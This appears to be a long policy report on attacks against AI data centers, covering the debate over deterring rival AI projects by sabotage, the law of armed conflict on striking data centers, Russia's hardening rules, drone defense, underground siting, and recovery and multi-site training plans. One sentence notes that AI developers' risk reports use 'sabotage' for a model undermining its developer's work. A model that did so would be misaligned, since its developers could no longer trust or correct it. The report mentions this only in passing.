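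The incentive to strike first is weaker for data centers than for nuclear missiles. Destroying an enemy's missiles on the ground can prevent it from firing them, but an enemy that loses a data center can still retaliate with missiles and cyberattacks. The defender of MAIM made this point too. Striking first would therefore not protect the attacker's own project, and might lead the enemy to destroy it. States have a stronger incentive to finish their projects quickly and in secret. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use the new AI to block an attack.

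Hardening can provoke an attack while it is under way. If *q* is 0.5 today and will be 0.2 when a protected site opens, an attack is worthwhile only before the opening, so a rival that might have waited has a reason to act at once. States can reduce this danger by hardening their sites early, before anyone thinks superintelligence is close. Hardening them in the middle of a crisis, when *p* is high and both sides are watching construction, would be much riskier.

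Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They have a point, since poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could frighten a government even if no one had written a theory of sabotage. But a government that prepares attacks, announces them and leaves its own sites exposed adds to the risk, unless the threat slows the race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, considers a similar question, whether the greatest risk comes from the uncertain period before human-level AI or from the race itself.

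Mazarr proposes combining restraint with resilience instead. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also hide, disperse and defend its own infrastructure, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and keep the ability to retaliate. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. Under his plan, each country would also need to track the other's progress closely, which would be harder if both hid and dispersed their sites.

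RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries, aiming neither to win the race nor to slow it. A developer's sites could then survive an attack, but nothing in the strategy would stop a reckless project. Supporters of keeping sites vulnerable say the main benefit is that such projects can be stopped.

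Barnett and Scher say that under a threat of sabotage, developers' defenses would have to keep out terrorists and criminals while letting rival governments look in and, if necessary, interfere. A developer could hardly make its defenses that selective, especially if AI gave small groups the hacking abilities of a state. Delaney lists deliberately keeping cybersecurity below the highest level as a policy for those who prefer MAIM to an American race. An American company that followed it would make its model easier for China to monitor, but also easier to steal.

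Inspections could let a government see a rival's work without weakening the defenses that keep criminals out. Delaney recommends research on verification whichever side of the argument is right, and Hendrycks and Khoja write that verification could eventually supplement spying and sabotage as a basis for deterrence. Barnett and Scher go further and favor an international halt on frontier AI development. They think threats of sabotage carry a high risk of war, and warn that even if the threats kept the peace, countries might rush to build a dangerous superintelligence for the money.

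## When a data center may lawfully be attacked in war

Two bodies of international law determine whether a strike on a data center is lawful. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force against another state. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs what each side may attack once they are fighting, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Ukraine has a right to defend itself against Russia's invasion, for example, but that right does not make every building in Russia a lawful target.

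### The rules for choosing a target

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only military objectives, and every other object is civilian.

Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for military objectives. Objects must by their "nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action". Destroying, capturing or disabling them must also, "in the circumstances ruling at the time", offer "a definite military advantage". The important words for data centers are "use" (what the site does now) and "purpose" (what the enemy intends to do with it). Kubo Mačák, a specialist quoted in Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, says storing military intelligence or running military AI tools might qualify. He doesn't think hosting propaganda accounts is enough, according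 to UA.News.

The advantage gained from an attack must be military. Michael Schmitt, a law professor, says economic and psychological gains do not count, including pressure on an enemy to give up the fight. He also holds that an attacker must assess each building separately, according to *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, a Lieber Institute article about Ukraine's strikes on a Russian retailer's warehouses. Yandex's importance to the Russian economy would therefore not justify hitting its data centers. The United States takes a broader view than most countries and also counts industries that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports, as lawful targets.

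The rule of proportionality prohibits attacking even a military objective if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is and choosing a weapon that does less harm to civilians. The defender must keep civilians and military objectives apart as far as feasible, but the attacker must still follow the other rules if the defender fails to do so.

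### Which states the treaty binds

Russia, Ukraine, China, the UAE and Bahrain are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Iran, Israel and the United States are not. The treaty therefore applies between Russia and Ukraine. Only customary law, which comes from states' consistent practice, governs Iran's strikes on the Gulf states, and it would also govern a war between the United States and China.

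This makes little difference in most respects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes these rules, considers the definition of a military objective to be customary law. The US Defense Department's manual uses the same definition, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a March 2026 legal analysis from Just Security.

The treaty forbids attacks on civilian objects in reprisal, but it is less settled whether customary law does. A senior official told Politico that Ukraine had wanted to show Russia that "both sides can play in this game". If the Yandex sites were civilian, that motive is no defense. Iran had a stronger argument when it described its July missile strike in Bahrain as a response to an American attack on a nuclear plant. Even where reprisals are lawful, they must be a last resort and aim to make the enemy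 obey the law again.

### Shared buildings, doubt and indirect harm

Suppose a data hall has 100 racks, and an army uses five of them to plan operations. A missile can't hit only those five. Lawyers generally agree that the whole building becomes a military objective, but disagree about the other 95 racks. Just Security attributes to the United States and Israel the view that the attacker can leave them out of the proportionality calculation because they are part of the target. The ICRC's view is that the attacker has to count them as civilian losses. The attacker might also have to consider a cyberattack that disables only the military's access.

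An attacker may not know which customers use a data center. If in doubt, the attacker must generally treat the site as civilian, though how certain it must be is not settled. Just Security suggests that this depends partly on the value of the target and the harm that a mistake would do. The Fars news agency implied that Iran attacked Amazon's site to find out whether it served the US military. An attack for that purpose would be unlawful, because an attacker must establish the site's military use beforehand.

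Indirect harm counts if the attacker could foresee it and it leads to death, injury or physical damage. A hospital that can't treat patients because its records are offline is a clear case. Inconvenience doesn't count, and it is unsettled whether a system's loss of function does. Much of the disruption after the Yandex strikes, such as cancelled pizza orders and postponed court hearings, might therefore have no legal weight, although it affected many people. Operators rarely publish which services run in a given building, so an attacker might plausibly not foresee some effects. That excuse has been weaker since March 2026, when the Gulf strikes showed what happens to banks and payment companies if a cloud region fails.

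Commentators also disagree about whether a server is a military objective when the military data on it is backed up elsewhere. Just Security argues that destroying one of several copies still brings a definite advantage, though the advantage is small and so can justify less civilian harm. In Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy suggest that the advantage may be too small for the server to qualify. If they are right, spreading military computing across many sites could make attacking each site unlawful as well as less rewarding.

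### Is data an object?

Additional Protocol I protects civilian objects, which it defines as objects that are not military objectives, but it doesn't define "object" itself. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) doesn't define the word either, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024).

Many specialists think only tangible things count as objects. On their view, erasing a civilian database does not violate the ban on attacking civilian objects unless it also causes physical harm, or perhaps stops equipment from working. Critics reply that this would protect a paper archive more than its digital replacement. The ICRC has made a similar argument about essential civilian data such as tax and medical records. Hospitals' data has some protection on either view, because the law specially protects medical services.

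The dispute matters less for a drone strike, since servers are certainly objects. It still affects whether the attacker must count lost data, such as the customer records that Amazon and Yandex could not restore, as well as the damaged machines. For a cyberattack, it could determine whether the rules on targets apply at all. If an intruder erased a training run's checkpoints but left the hardware intact, the narrow view might mean that no "attack" had taken place. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, notes that lawyers also disagree about operations that only manipulate data. Covert tampering with a model's weights might therefore fall outside the rules too.

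### A commercial cloud site said to host military work

Armed forces use commercial clouds. Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on one, and Amazon hosts Maven, an American military system, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. But a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon doesn't make every Amazon building a military objective. To qualify as one, the building Iran hit had to be in military use or intended for it.

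Just Security found no public evidence that any of the armies involved used the Gulf sites. American rules normally require contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official approves an exception. Just Security considers the military more likely to use such a site to run AI than to store data, because a nearby data center responds faster.

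Whether the strikes were lawful therefore depends on what ran in each building in March 2026, what Iran knew about it, and whether losing it would have hindered military operations. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher quoted by Euronews, thought it "very likely" that the site was purely civilian and the strike unlawful. Just Security reaches no final judgment but concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to acquire one. The available evidence favors Boulanin's conclusion, though only Amazon and its customers could confirm it.

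Iran has claimed a much wider right to attack. On 11 March the IRGC listed offices and research centers of companies including Google, Nvidia and IBM as targets. Iran's military command said that as the war expanded to infrastructure, "the scope of Iran's legitimate targets expands", according to NDTV's *Amazon Centres To Banks, Iran's 'Target List' Of Tech Firms*. A state can't widen the legal definition by announcing a wider war. The same definition applies to Iran's enemies. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the IRGC. A site that served the IRGC would be easier to justify as a target, but the attackers would need separate evidence for the other.

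Victims may get little help from courts. According to Meduza, the ICC issued warrants in 2024 for four senior Russian officials over strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, but Iran, the UAE and Bahrain have not joined the court. Companies seeking compensation also face an unfavorable precedent. Tech Policy Press cites an old case in which a tribunal ruled that the United States did not have to pay for a private company's telegraph cables. The company's contract had required it to carry Spanish government messages during the Spanish-American War.

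### A national AI supercomputer used mainly for civilian services

Yandex, which runs a search engine and a taxi service, trained a language model on its supercomputers. No fixed share of military work makes such a machine a military objective. It could qualify if it spent 2% of its time choosing missile targets, while a machine that spent half its time on soldiers' pension records might not.

Alcala and Nasu go further, arguing that a data center can qualify even when no army is using it. A contract for military use could be evidence of the enemy's intent, and an exceptionally powerful computer could give the enemy another way to run battlefield simulations. They point to El Capitan, an American supercomputer that supports nuclear weapons simulations. Just Security uses a stricter standard, requiring future military use to be close to certain.

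The stricter standard is more convincing for AI hardware. Almost any large AI cluster could run military simulations, so if that capability were enough to make a cluster a military objective, hardly any in a country at war would count as civilian. Alcala and Nasu limit their argument by accepting that even a valuable computer may not qualify if the enemy has alternatives. That limit would protect Russian supercomputers less than American ones, because sanctions make Russia's harder to replace.

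According to Just Security, a site does not remain a lawful target merely because someone once trained a military model there, although updating the model for use in the war would count. An attacker would have to show what the supercomputer was doing or would do next, and that Russia could not easily do the work elsewhere. Sberbank does not plan to start up its machine at Balakovo until 2027, so only the machine's intended use could matter.

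If Ukraine's strike on Sasovo was aimed at the defense supplier's factory on the same site as the data center, and the factory was a military objective, the law would treat the damage to the data center as incidental. Ukraine would then have to justify that damage under the rule of proportionality, but it would not have to show that the supercomputers had any military use.

### A private training site attacked in peacetime

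If a government that is not at war bombs a foreign company's training site because it fears what the finished model could do, the UN Charter gives little support for calling the attack self-defense. Hendrycks and Khoja do call it that in their defense of MAIM.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Bombing a privately owned data center in another state is covered, because the bomb would fall on that state's territory. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if the threatened use of force would be, so announcing a policy of bombing data centers could itself break the law. Covert methods are harder to classify. A cyberattack that wrecked a data center's chillers would probably count as force. One that only slowed a training run probably would not, though it could still be unlawful interference.

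The UN Charter allows force if the Security Council authorizes it, but the United States and China can each veto that. The Charter also preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may act shortly before an attack. The classic standard dates from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

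A training run rarely fits that description. The run may fail, its owner may never use the model as a weapon, and governments may have months to negotiate. The nearest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor, which Israel also defended as a response to a future danger. The Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing as a violation of the UN Charter. Fear that a developer will lose control of its AI is an even weaker basis for claiming self-defense, because an accident is not an armed attack. States can sometimes plead necessity when they break a rule to avert a grave danger, but necessity doesn't excuse aggression.

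Supporters of a preventive strike could answer that imminence should depend on whether a country is about to lose its last chance to act, not on how soon the attack will come. If a superintelligence could disable a country's defenses within hours, a government that waited until an attack was imminent in the usual sense would be unable to defend itself. The argument has some official support. The United States' 2002 security strategy called for a broader idea of imminence, and Britain's attorney general said in 2017 that one factor was whether there would be another opportunity to act.

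But a last chance to act matters only if the rival is likely to attack. Otherwise, two rivals with similar training runs could each claim a right to bomb the other on the same day. The case would be much stronger if talks had failed and the threatened government had proof that its rival planned to use the model against the government's nuclear forces as soon as training ended. Without such evidence, bombing the data center would be preventive war.

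The attacker would also have to obey the law of armed conflict from the first bomb, since that bomb would start an armed conflict. Even a state with a valid claim of self-defense would need to show that the training site was a military objective. Alcala and Nasu's argument about intended use might help show this, but it concerns what a state may attack during a war, so it can't justify starting one.

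### Separating and marking military computing

Armed forces could reduce the danger to civilians by not sharing data centers with them. Just Security gives the example of South Korea, which built a separate data center for its military. When North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. Armed forces that need a commercial supplier can ask for separate equipment, and Amazon already offers the US Defense Department self-contained modular data centers. If sharing is unavoidable, armed forces can at least stay out of buildings that serve hospitals and banks.

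The law requires governments to separate military from civilian computing only where feasible, which leaves them considerable discretion. Israel says that commercial clouds give it capabilities it could not get from state-owned data centers. Demand for such computing may also grow. According to *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), American AI systems reportedly helped identify and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. An army can't easily move its work out of a shared building after the first strike. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers may determine the risk to civilians in wartime.

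Separation protects a civilian site only if the enemy knows about the separation and believes it is real. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", an electronic equivalent of the red cross, to identify the computers of medical and humanitarian organizations. A cyber attacker could use it to avoid a hospital's servers, but a drone strike on the building housing them could not be that selective.

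States could also agree on a visible sign for purely civilian data centers. Additional Protocol I already provides one for dams and nuclear power plants: three bright orange circles in a row. Someone would have to inspect the marked sites, or armies could hide military work inside them. Some operators might refuse the sign, since an enemy willing to break the law could use it to find their data centers.

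## Hardening, dispersal and recovery

Operators can limit the harm from an attack by hardening a site or dispersing its work across several sites, even if they can't rely on an enemy to obey the law of war. Russia has the most concrete public program for both, and began work on it before Ukraine hit Yandex.

### Russia's rules for data centers

A decree that took effect on 24 August 2026 lets the Russian government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if the owners have not protected it well enough, including against drones. Kommersant reports that the decree covers energy, industry, communications, transport and logistics. It doesn't name data centers, but the government can add other sites it considers especially important.

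The decree also doesn't explain what would trigger a takeover, or where an owner's duties end and the Defense Ministry's begin. Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, said the government would use the power selectively, according to Kommersant. The lawyer Sarkis Darbinyan told the newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets that defending against missiles and drones is the state's job and that the decree shifts it to business. He has a point, since a company that puts up nets still can't run a national air defense network.

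*Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported on 4 September that some operators had begun strengthening their outdoor equipment. Five weeks later, all three Yandex sites had been hit.

The digital ministry then approved more detailed guidance, which Kommersant reported on 25 October. The guidance applies to planned, unfinished and working data centers, whoever owns them, and divides the critical ones into three categories. The table combines the definitions in Kommersant with the building types listed by the technology site iXBT.

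| Category | What the loss of the site could do | Recommended building |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Disrupt key state functions for an hour or more | Underground or in a bunker |
| K2 | Disrupt important regional or industry systems for four hours or more | Permanent building above ground |
| K3 | Cause serious losses to particular organizations | Ordinary building above ground |

Existing sites should be made harder to see from the air. They should also combine jamming and other drone defenses with stronger structures that protect the server halls, cooling and power from blast and fragments. For siting, the guidance also considers the distance to the border, airfields, energy facilities and transport hubs.

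These categories are based on how a failure would affect the state, not on how hard the equipment is to replace. A cluster that trained AI models but ran no public services could fall into K3 and be housed in the weakest building, even if sanctions made its chips nearly impossible to replace.

A second decree, signed on 2 November, orders the owners of private data centers to reserve 10% of their space and capacity. They can keep using the reserve but must hand it over within a day if a government commission asks for it, according to the Russian magazine Expert. The ministry warned commercial operators that the state might take over sites that missed the 12 November deadline.

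Kommersant puts Russia's total capacity at about 1,800 MW, while other published figures imply about 1,050 MW. A reserve of a tenth would be 105 to 180 MW, less the share of the state sites that the decree exempts. That is close to the 115 MW Yandex lost. The consultant Sergei Kudryashov told Expert that the reserve is an emergency mechanism and does not keep a service running on its own. An AI developer would also need chips to put in the empty racks.

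### The claim that protection adds 5 to 10%

Roman Chustuzian, senior investment director at the Russian firm Kama Flow, has made the main public argument that hardening is worth the money. He told Kommersant that even if shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections added 5–10% to a site's cost, that would be small compared with losing 87% of its value and months of work. TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* quotes him in English, but neither it nor the Russian version explains where the 87% comes from.

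The estimate that extra protection adds 5–10% to the cost of a data center is at least consistent with other Russian estimates. Kama Flow puts the cost of a 20 MW data center without servers at about 12 billion rubles, so the extra protection would cost 600 million to 1.2 billion. Other industry sources said full protection for a large site would cost at least hundreds of millions of rubles.

The 87% seems to reflect near-total destruction rather than a typical strike. At Kaluga, for example, drones disabled several modules, but the rest of the site kept working. Chustuzian's comparison also leaves out the probability of an attack. Nets provide no benefit if a site is never attacked, and they may not prevent a fire if it is.

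His figure is also easy to confuse with a forecast that customers will pay about 10% more for data center services. Experts cited by CNews expect a permanent price rise of 5–10% on top of inflation, and they think the protective work could take six months to a year.

### Detecting and stopping drones

The first layer of protection is to detect an approaching drone and bring it down. Operators can combine radar, cameras and radio sensors to find it, and jammers can break its link to its pilot or confuse its navigation. Stokel-Walker notes that some newer drones send no radio control signals, so sensors that detect those signals and jammers that block them don't work against these drones.

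Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, wants mobile fire groups (armed teams that move to where they are needed) as part of an "active defense" of data centers. If a team stops 90% of drones, and each interception is independent, an attack by ten drones still has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. A drone shot down above the roof can also start a fire when it lands. Antoniuk cites a leaked document in which the oil company Rosneft acknowledged that many such defenses could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris.

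Detection is also useful without weapons. If radar detects a drone 15 kilometers away and it flies at 180 kilometers an hour, the operator has five minutes' warning. That could be enough to get staff to shelter, close the air intakes and start saving a checkpoint.

### Who may lawfully bring down a drone

In most countries, the owner of a data center can legally monitor a hostile drone but not disable it. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime, and the Communications Act bans jamming. In 2020 four federal agencies warned that even detecting a drone might break wiretapping laws if the equipment intercepts its communications, though ordinary cameras and radar raise fewer legal problems.

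Congress long allowed only the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security to stop drones, each for particular purposes. In December 2025 it passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which extended such powers to state and local police with the necessary training, but not to private guards. John Bekisz, a security consultant who works with data center operators, said in an article reposted on longform.social that operators also can't legally surround their sites with surface-to-air missiles. He thinks car bombs and smuggled explosives are the more likely danger in the United States.

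Britain also bans using jammers, under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, and in the European Union each member state decides who may act against a drone. Private operators in both generally depend on the police or the armed forces, who can help on five minutes' warning only if an authorized team is already nearby. A government that wants defenses at an AI campus must therefore station its own people there or give trained guards new powers. Guards with those powers might jam an air ambulance or shoot down a hobbyist's drone by mistake.

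### Shielding power and cooling equipment

Outdoor equipment needs its own protection. According to Kommersant, the regional governor reported damage to transformer equipment and a warehouse at VK's site near St. Petersburg, although VK said its services were running normally.

Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute told Stokel-Walker that operators could build screens around generators and ventilation units, and hang nets or screens to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Walls can stop fragments from a near miss, such as the one that cut power to an Amazon zone in Bahrain. A metal grid overhead may make a small drone explode before it reaches the equipment, but a heavy warhead could destroy both the grid and the equipment.

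Shielding also has to let heat out. If a wall stands too close to a cooling unit, its fans can draw their own hot exhaust back in, and the hall may have to run at reduced power in hot weather. Shielding therefore works better if engineers plan it with the cooling system than if the operator adds it after the first air raid.

Interest in this kind of protection is spreading beyond Russia. In November 2026 the Finnish materials company Betolar agreed to design drone protection for a European data center operator, with plans to extend it to the operator's other sites, according to Rakennuslehti's *Betolar suunnittelee droonisuojausratkaisun datakeskusoperaattorille* (2026). The announcement omits the price and the operator's name.

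### Fire zones and air intakes

If a drone gets through, the damage depends largely on how far the fire, smoke and water spread. Thick walls between halls can confine a fire for an hour or more if builders have sealed the openings around cables and pipes. Separate drains can stop firefighting water from flowing into the next hall. Each hall also needs its own power switch, so that firefighters can cut its power without shutting down servers the fire hasn't reached.

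Kaluga failed only partially, while Yandex's two smaller sites stopped completely, which is weak evidence that such separation works. But the difference could also be due to where the drones landed.

Sites that cool their servers with outside air also need to protect their air intakes. An operator can put the intakes on different sides of the building and fit them with dampers, flaps that close when a sensor detects smoke. But closing the dampers also cuts off the cooling, so the hall needs either backup cooling that doesn't draw in outside air or a quick, automatic shutdown. Liquid cooling reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because fans usually still cool some parts.

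The Russian estimates don't include a separate price for these measures. The measures probably cost little in a new building, where an architect can include them in the design, and much more in one already in operation. They also protect against ordinary fires, which makes them easier to justify than jammers at a site that drones may never attack.

### Underground sites and distant ones

Several companies already run data centers underground. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof has one called Pionen in a former civil defense bunker in Stockholm. In Norway, Green Mountain uses a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger, and Lefdal Mine Datacenter uses an old mine on the coast. Both Norwegian sites use cold fjord water for cooling.

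Rock protects the servers well, but electricity has to come in from the surface and heat has to get out. An attacker who can't reach the chips may still be able to reach the power line or the water intake. Heat becomes a serious constraint at the size of the largest AI campuses. A 1 GW site that released its heat into water, warming the water by 10°C, would need about 24 cubic meters per second, the flow of a small river. The Lefdal mine is beside a fjord, which is rare for a mine, and its operator advertises room for more than 200 MW, about a fifth of that load.

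The consultancy iKS-Consulting estimates that an underground data center in Russia costs 30–40% more than the usual 1.2–1.3 billion rubles per megawatt. The difference is roughly €3–5 million per megawatt, based on the euro figures in tv3.lt's *„Turime lįsti po žeme“*. Builders have to pay for waterproofing, shaft ventilation, escape routes and hoists to lower the equipment. If the estimate excludes servers, the premium on a whole AI site would be smaller, perhaps 15–20%, because chips make up about half the cost.

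Russia's state-controlled telecom company Rostelecom is developing underground sites, reportedly with the mining company Nornickel. Artyom Semenikhin, an independent expert, forecasts that if attacks get worse, Russia could have five to ten such sites of 5 to 10 MW each by 2031. Their combined capacity would be 25 to 100 MW, less than Yandex lost in four days. Underground halls of that size could protect checkpoints, control systems and essential state services, but not house a frontier training run.

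Data centers can also be moved farther from the enemy. Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex Ukraine, estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centers are in and around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. The ministry wants more of them in regions with spare electricity, such as the Urals and Eastern Siberia. In 2023 it advised government agencies to spread their systems among distant sites, which experts then thought might raise the agencies' computing costs by up to 10%.

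The need for electricity makes such a move harder. Konstantin Stepanov of the operator RTK-TsOD told Kommersant that the main limit on large new sites is still how much power is available and how soon. An AI campus would ideally be near a big power plant, but the guidance treats nearby energy facilities as a siting risk. According to Inc. Russia, the country has 42 data center projects at various stages, mostly outside the Moscow region, but has not guaranteed them power.

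A developer could also train its models abroad. Training can be done at a distant site more easily than running a taxi app, because no user is waiting for an instant reply. Russia now allows companies to use foreign computing power temporarily if the commission approves and the Federal Security Service (FSB) agrees. Shadayev prefers that they move underground in Russia, which would keep the data under Russian control but within reach of Ukrainian attacks.

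### Critical-infrastructure status in Britain, Europe and the United States

Governments often classify an asset as critical infrastructure before spending much to protect it. Britain added data centers to its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gives operators closer government support in an emergency. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would also require data centers of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if they serve only their owner, to manage security risks and report serious incidents.

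The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, requires companies that sell data center services to protect their systems and the physical surroundings from all kinds of hazards. This requirement does not cover data centers that a company runs only for its own use. An AI developer that trains models in its own buildings could therefore fall outside it, although the developer's other services might bring it under different provisions. A companion directive deals with physical threats such as sabotage, but exempts digital infrastructure from its main duties because NIS2 already covers the sector.

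Data centers are not one of the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors the United States recognizes, though many fall under information technology or communications. *Data Center Security*, a guide published by the law firm WilmerHale on 13 November 2026, lists foreign investment reviews, rules on sensitive data and export controls as growing federal requirements for developers. These rules concern who can own a site or gain access to its data and chips, and do not require developers to build walls around transformers.

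Critical infrastructure status can give a data center's operator better warnings, higher priority for electricity after a blackout and a stronger claim on police protection, but it does not by itself stop drones. Russia's version goes much further because an owner who neglects protection may lose control of the site.

### What AI security standards leave out

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 organized criminals and insiders, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels rate protection against theft of a model's weights and don't measure how well a developer can keep a training run going.

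A site could reach SL5 and still stop operating if a pylon fell. Some SL5 measures, such as vetting staff and limiting who can enter the halls, would help against both theft and sabotage. Others could slow a recovery. For example, a developer that allows the weights on only a few machines in one guarded building may have no approved place to resume after a fire.

The leading developers' safety frameworks also emphasize preventing the theft of model weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's security levels to recommend protections against it, and Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, first applied in May 2025, has a similar purpose. In AI companies' risk reports, "sabotage" often refers to a model undermining its developer's work, not to someone bombing a data center.

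A safety framework can reasonably concentrate on theft, because a stolen model could harm the public, while the loss of a destroyed one mainly harms its owner. But a state that depended on AI for its defense would need a second standard, which could specify how much work a developer may lose in an attack, how soon training must resume and how many sites the developer must be able to survive losing at once.

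### Recovery plans for AI work

Backing up checkpoints is the cheapest part of a recovery plan. Each checkpoint is 30 terabytes, so the disks to store ten in each of two other cities would cost about $60,000, assuming $100 a terabyte. Some should be weeks old, in case tampering has spoiled the recent ones. Extra copies add to the risk of theft, so the developer should encrypt them and store the keys elsewhere.

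Replacement computing power is much harder to arrange. After the strikes, Yandex's cloud service limited the new resources customers could create because its remaining sites did not have enough free capacity. It also arranged for three competitors to take in customers' data and services quickly. A week later, Ukraine attacked a data center belonging to one of them, VK. A contract for spare capacity is more useful if the supplier's machines are out of the attacker's range.

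Ready-made data centers in shipping containers can't quickly replace a large loss of capacity. Some Russian suppliers now take six to eight months to deliver a container, up from one or two months. The largest containers built for AI draw about 300 kilowatts each, so replacing the 115 MW Yandex lost would take more than 380 of them. One manufacturer, Datark, builds up to 50 containers of all kinds a year.

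An AI developer could instead pay a cloud company for the right to take over a fixed number of chips within days. Until then, the cloud company could rent the chips cheaply to customers who accept that their work may stop at short notice. This would cost far less than leaving the chips idle. But if an attack hit several developers, they might all claim the same reserve.

Spare transformers are a simpler purchase. Suppose a transformer supplies 200 MW to a campus and a spare costs $10 million. At the revenue rates Crusoe's chief executive gives, 200 MW earns $8–16 million a day. The spare would pay for itself if it shortened an outage by little more than a day, and a new one can take years to arrive. The spare should be kept well away from the original, and the operator needs a crane and a crew that can install it.

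Ordering spares only after a war starts would be risky. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) warns that the US military relies on the same commercial power and server networks as industry, so a shortage of copper or transformer steel would slow both.

The plan also needs a realistic rehearsal. Yandex had practiced for the loss of only one data center when it lost three. An AI developer could move a live training run to its second site every three months and continue there for a while. If each move stopped training for a day, the four moves would take up about 1% of the year. The developer would learn whether a move takes a day or a month. At least one exercise should assume that the second site has also been lost.

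### Training one model at several sites

A developer that already trains a model at several sites has less to move after an attack. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across multiple data centers in 2023. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had linked its new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same job.

The difficulty is communication, since the processors ordinarily exchange results after every step. Two sites that each sent two terabytes every 20 seconds would need a link carrying 800 gigabits a second in each direction. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google DeepMind, eight groups of processors worked separately for hundreds of steps before combining results. This reduced communication 500-fold, which would cut average traffic in the example to 1.6 gigabits a second in each direction. The models performed as well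 as those trained in the usual way, and training still worked when some groups became unavailable. But the models were small, so the result is weaker evidence about frontier runs.

Whether survival alone justifies spreading a run across several sites depends on how much speed the developer gives up. Suppose a 100-day run loses its only site halfway through and finishes 57 days late, as in the earlier half-speed example. Now suppose the developer had instead divided the run equally among four sites, with communication slowing the work by a fixed percentage and the other three sites continuing without a pause after one is lost.

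| Slowdown from using four sites | Length without an attack | Length if one site is lost halfway | Chance of attack at which four sites are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 102 days | 119 days | 5% |
| 10% | 111 days | 130 days | 29% |

The last column gives the chance of losing a site during that one run, assuming the attacker hits a single site in either case. Few developers in peacetime would accept a 10% slowdown, but one that expected a war might accept 2%. Many will spread out anyway because no single place can supply enough electricity, and they will get the extra protection at little extra cost.

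Spreading a training run across several sites also gives an attacker more targets. Cutting a fiber-optic cable between sites would stop a run in which they exchange results at every step, but a run in which they exchange results rarely could continue for hours while engineers found another route. The developer needs at least two physically separate routes, encryption on each, trustworthy staff at every site, and software updates that reach one site at a time.

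### When spending 7% on protection pays

Chustuzian's argument needs a probability before an operator can use it. For a $10 billion site, 7% is $700 million. Assume that the site operates for ten years, that a disabling attack costs the owner $5 billion in repairs and lost business, and that protection prevents half of such attacks. If *p* is the yearly chance of a disabling attack without protection, spending the money pays when:

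10 × *p* × 0.5 × $5 billion > $700 million

The two sides are equal when *p* is 2.8%. The table shows how this break-even chance changes with the assumed loss and effectiveness. The last row uses Chustuzian's 87%.

| Loss from a disabling attack | Protection prevents 25% | Prevents 50% | Prevents 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 14% | 7% | 4.7% |
| $5 billion | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| $8.7 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

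The defenses' effectiveness is the least certain input, because nobody has published a test of how often nets, walls and jammers save a data center. The ten-year lifetime may also be too long for a site whose chips become outdated much sooner. Counting only the first five years would double the central figure from 2.8% to 5.6%. Keeping the full ten years but discounting future losses at 8% a year would raise it to about 4.2%.

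At a 2.8% yearly chance, about three of every 100 such sites would suffer a disabling attack each year. Nothing close to that has happened to American AI campuses, so an owner in Texas who expects peace to last would find it hard to justify the full 7%. An owner who saw a one-in-four chance of a disabling attack over the ten years would be near the break-even point.

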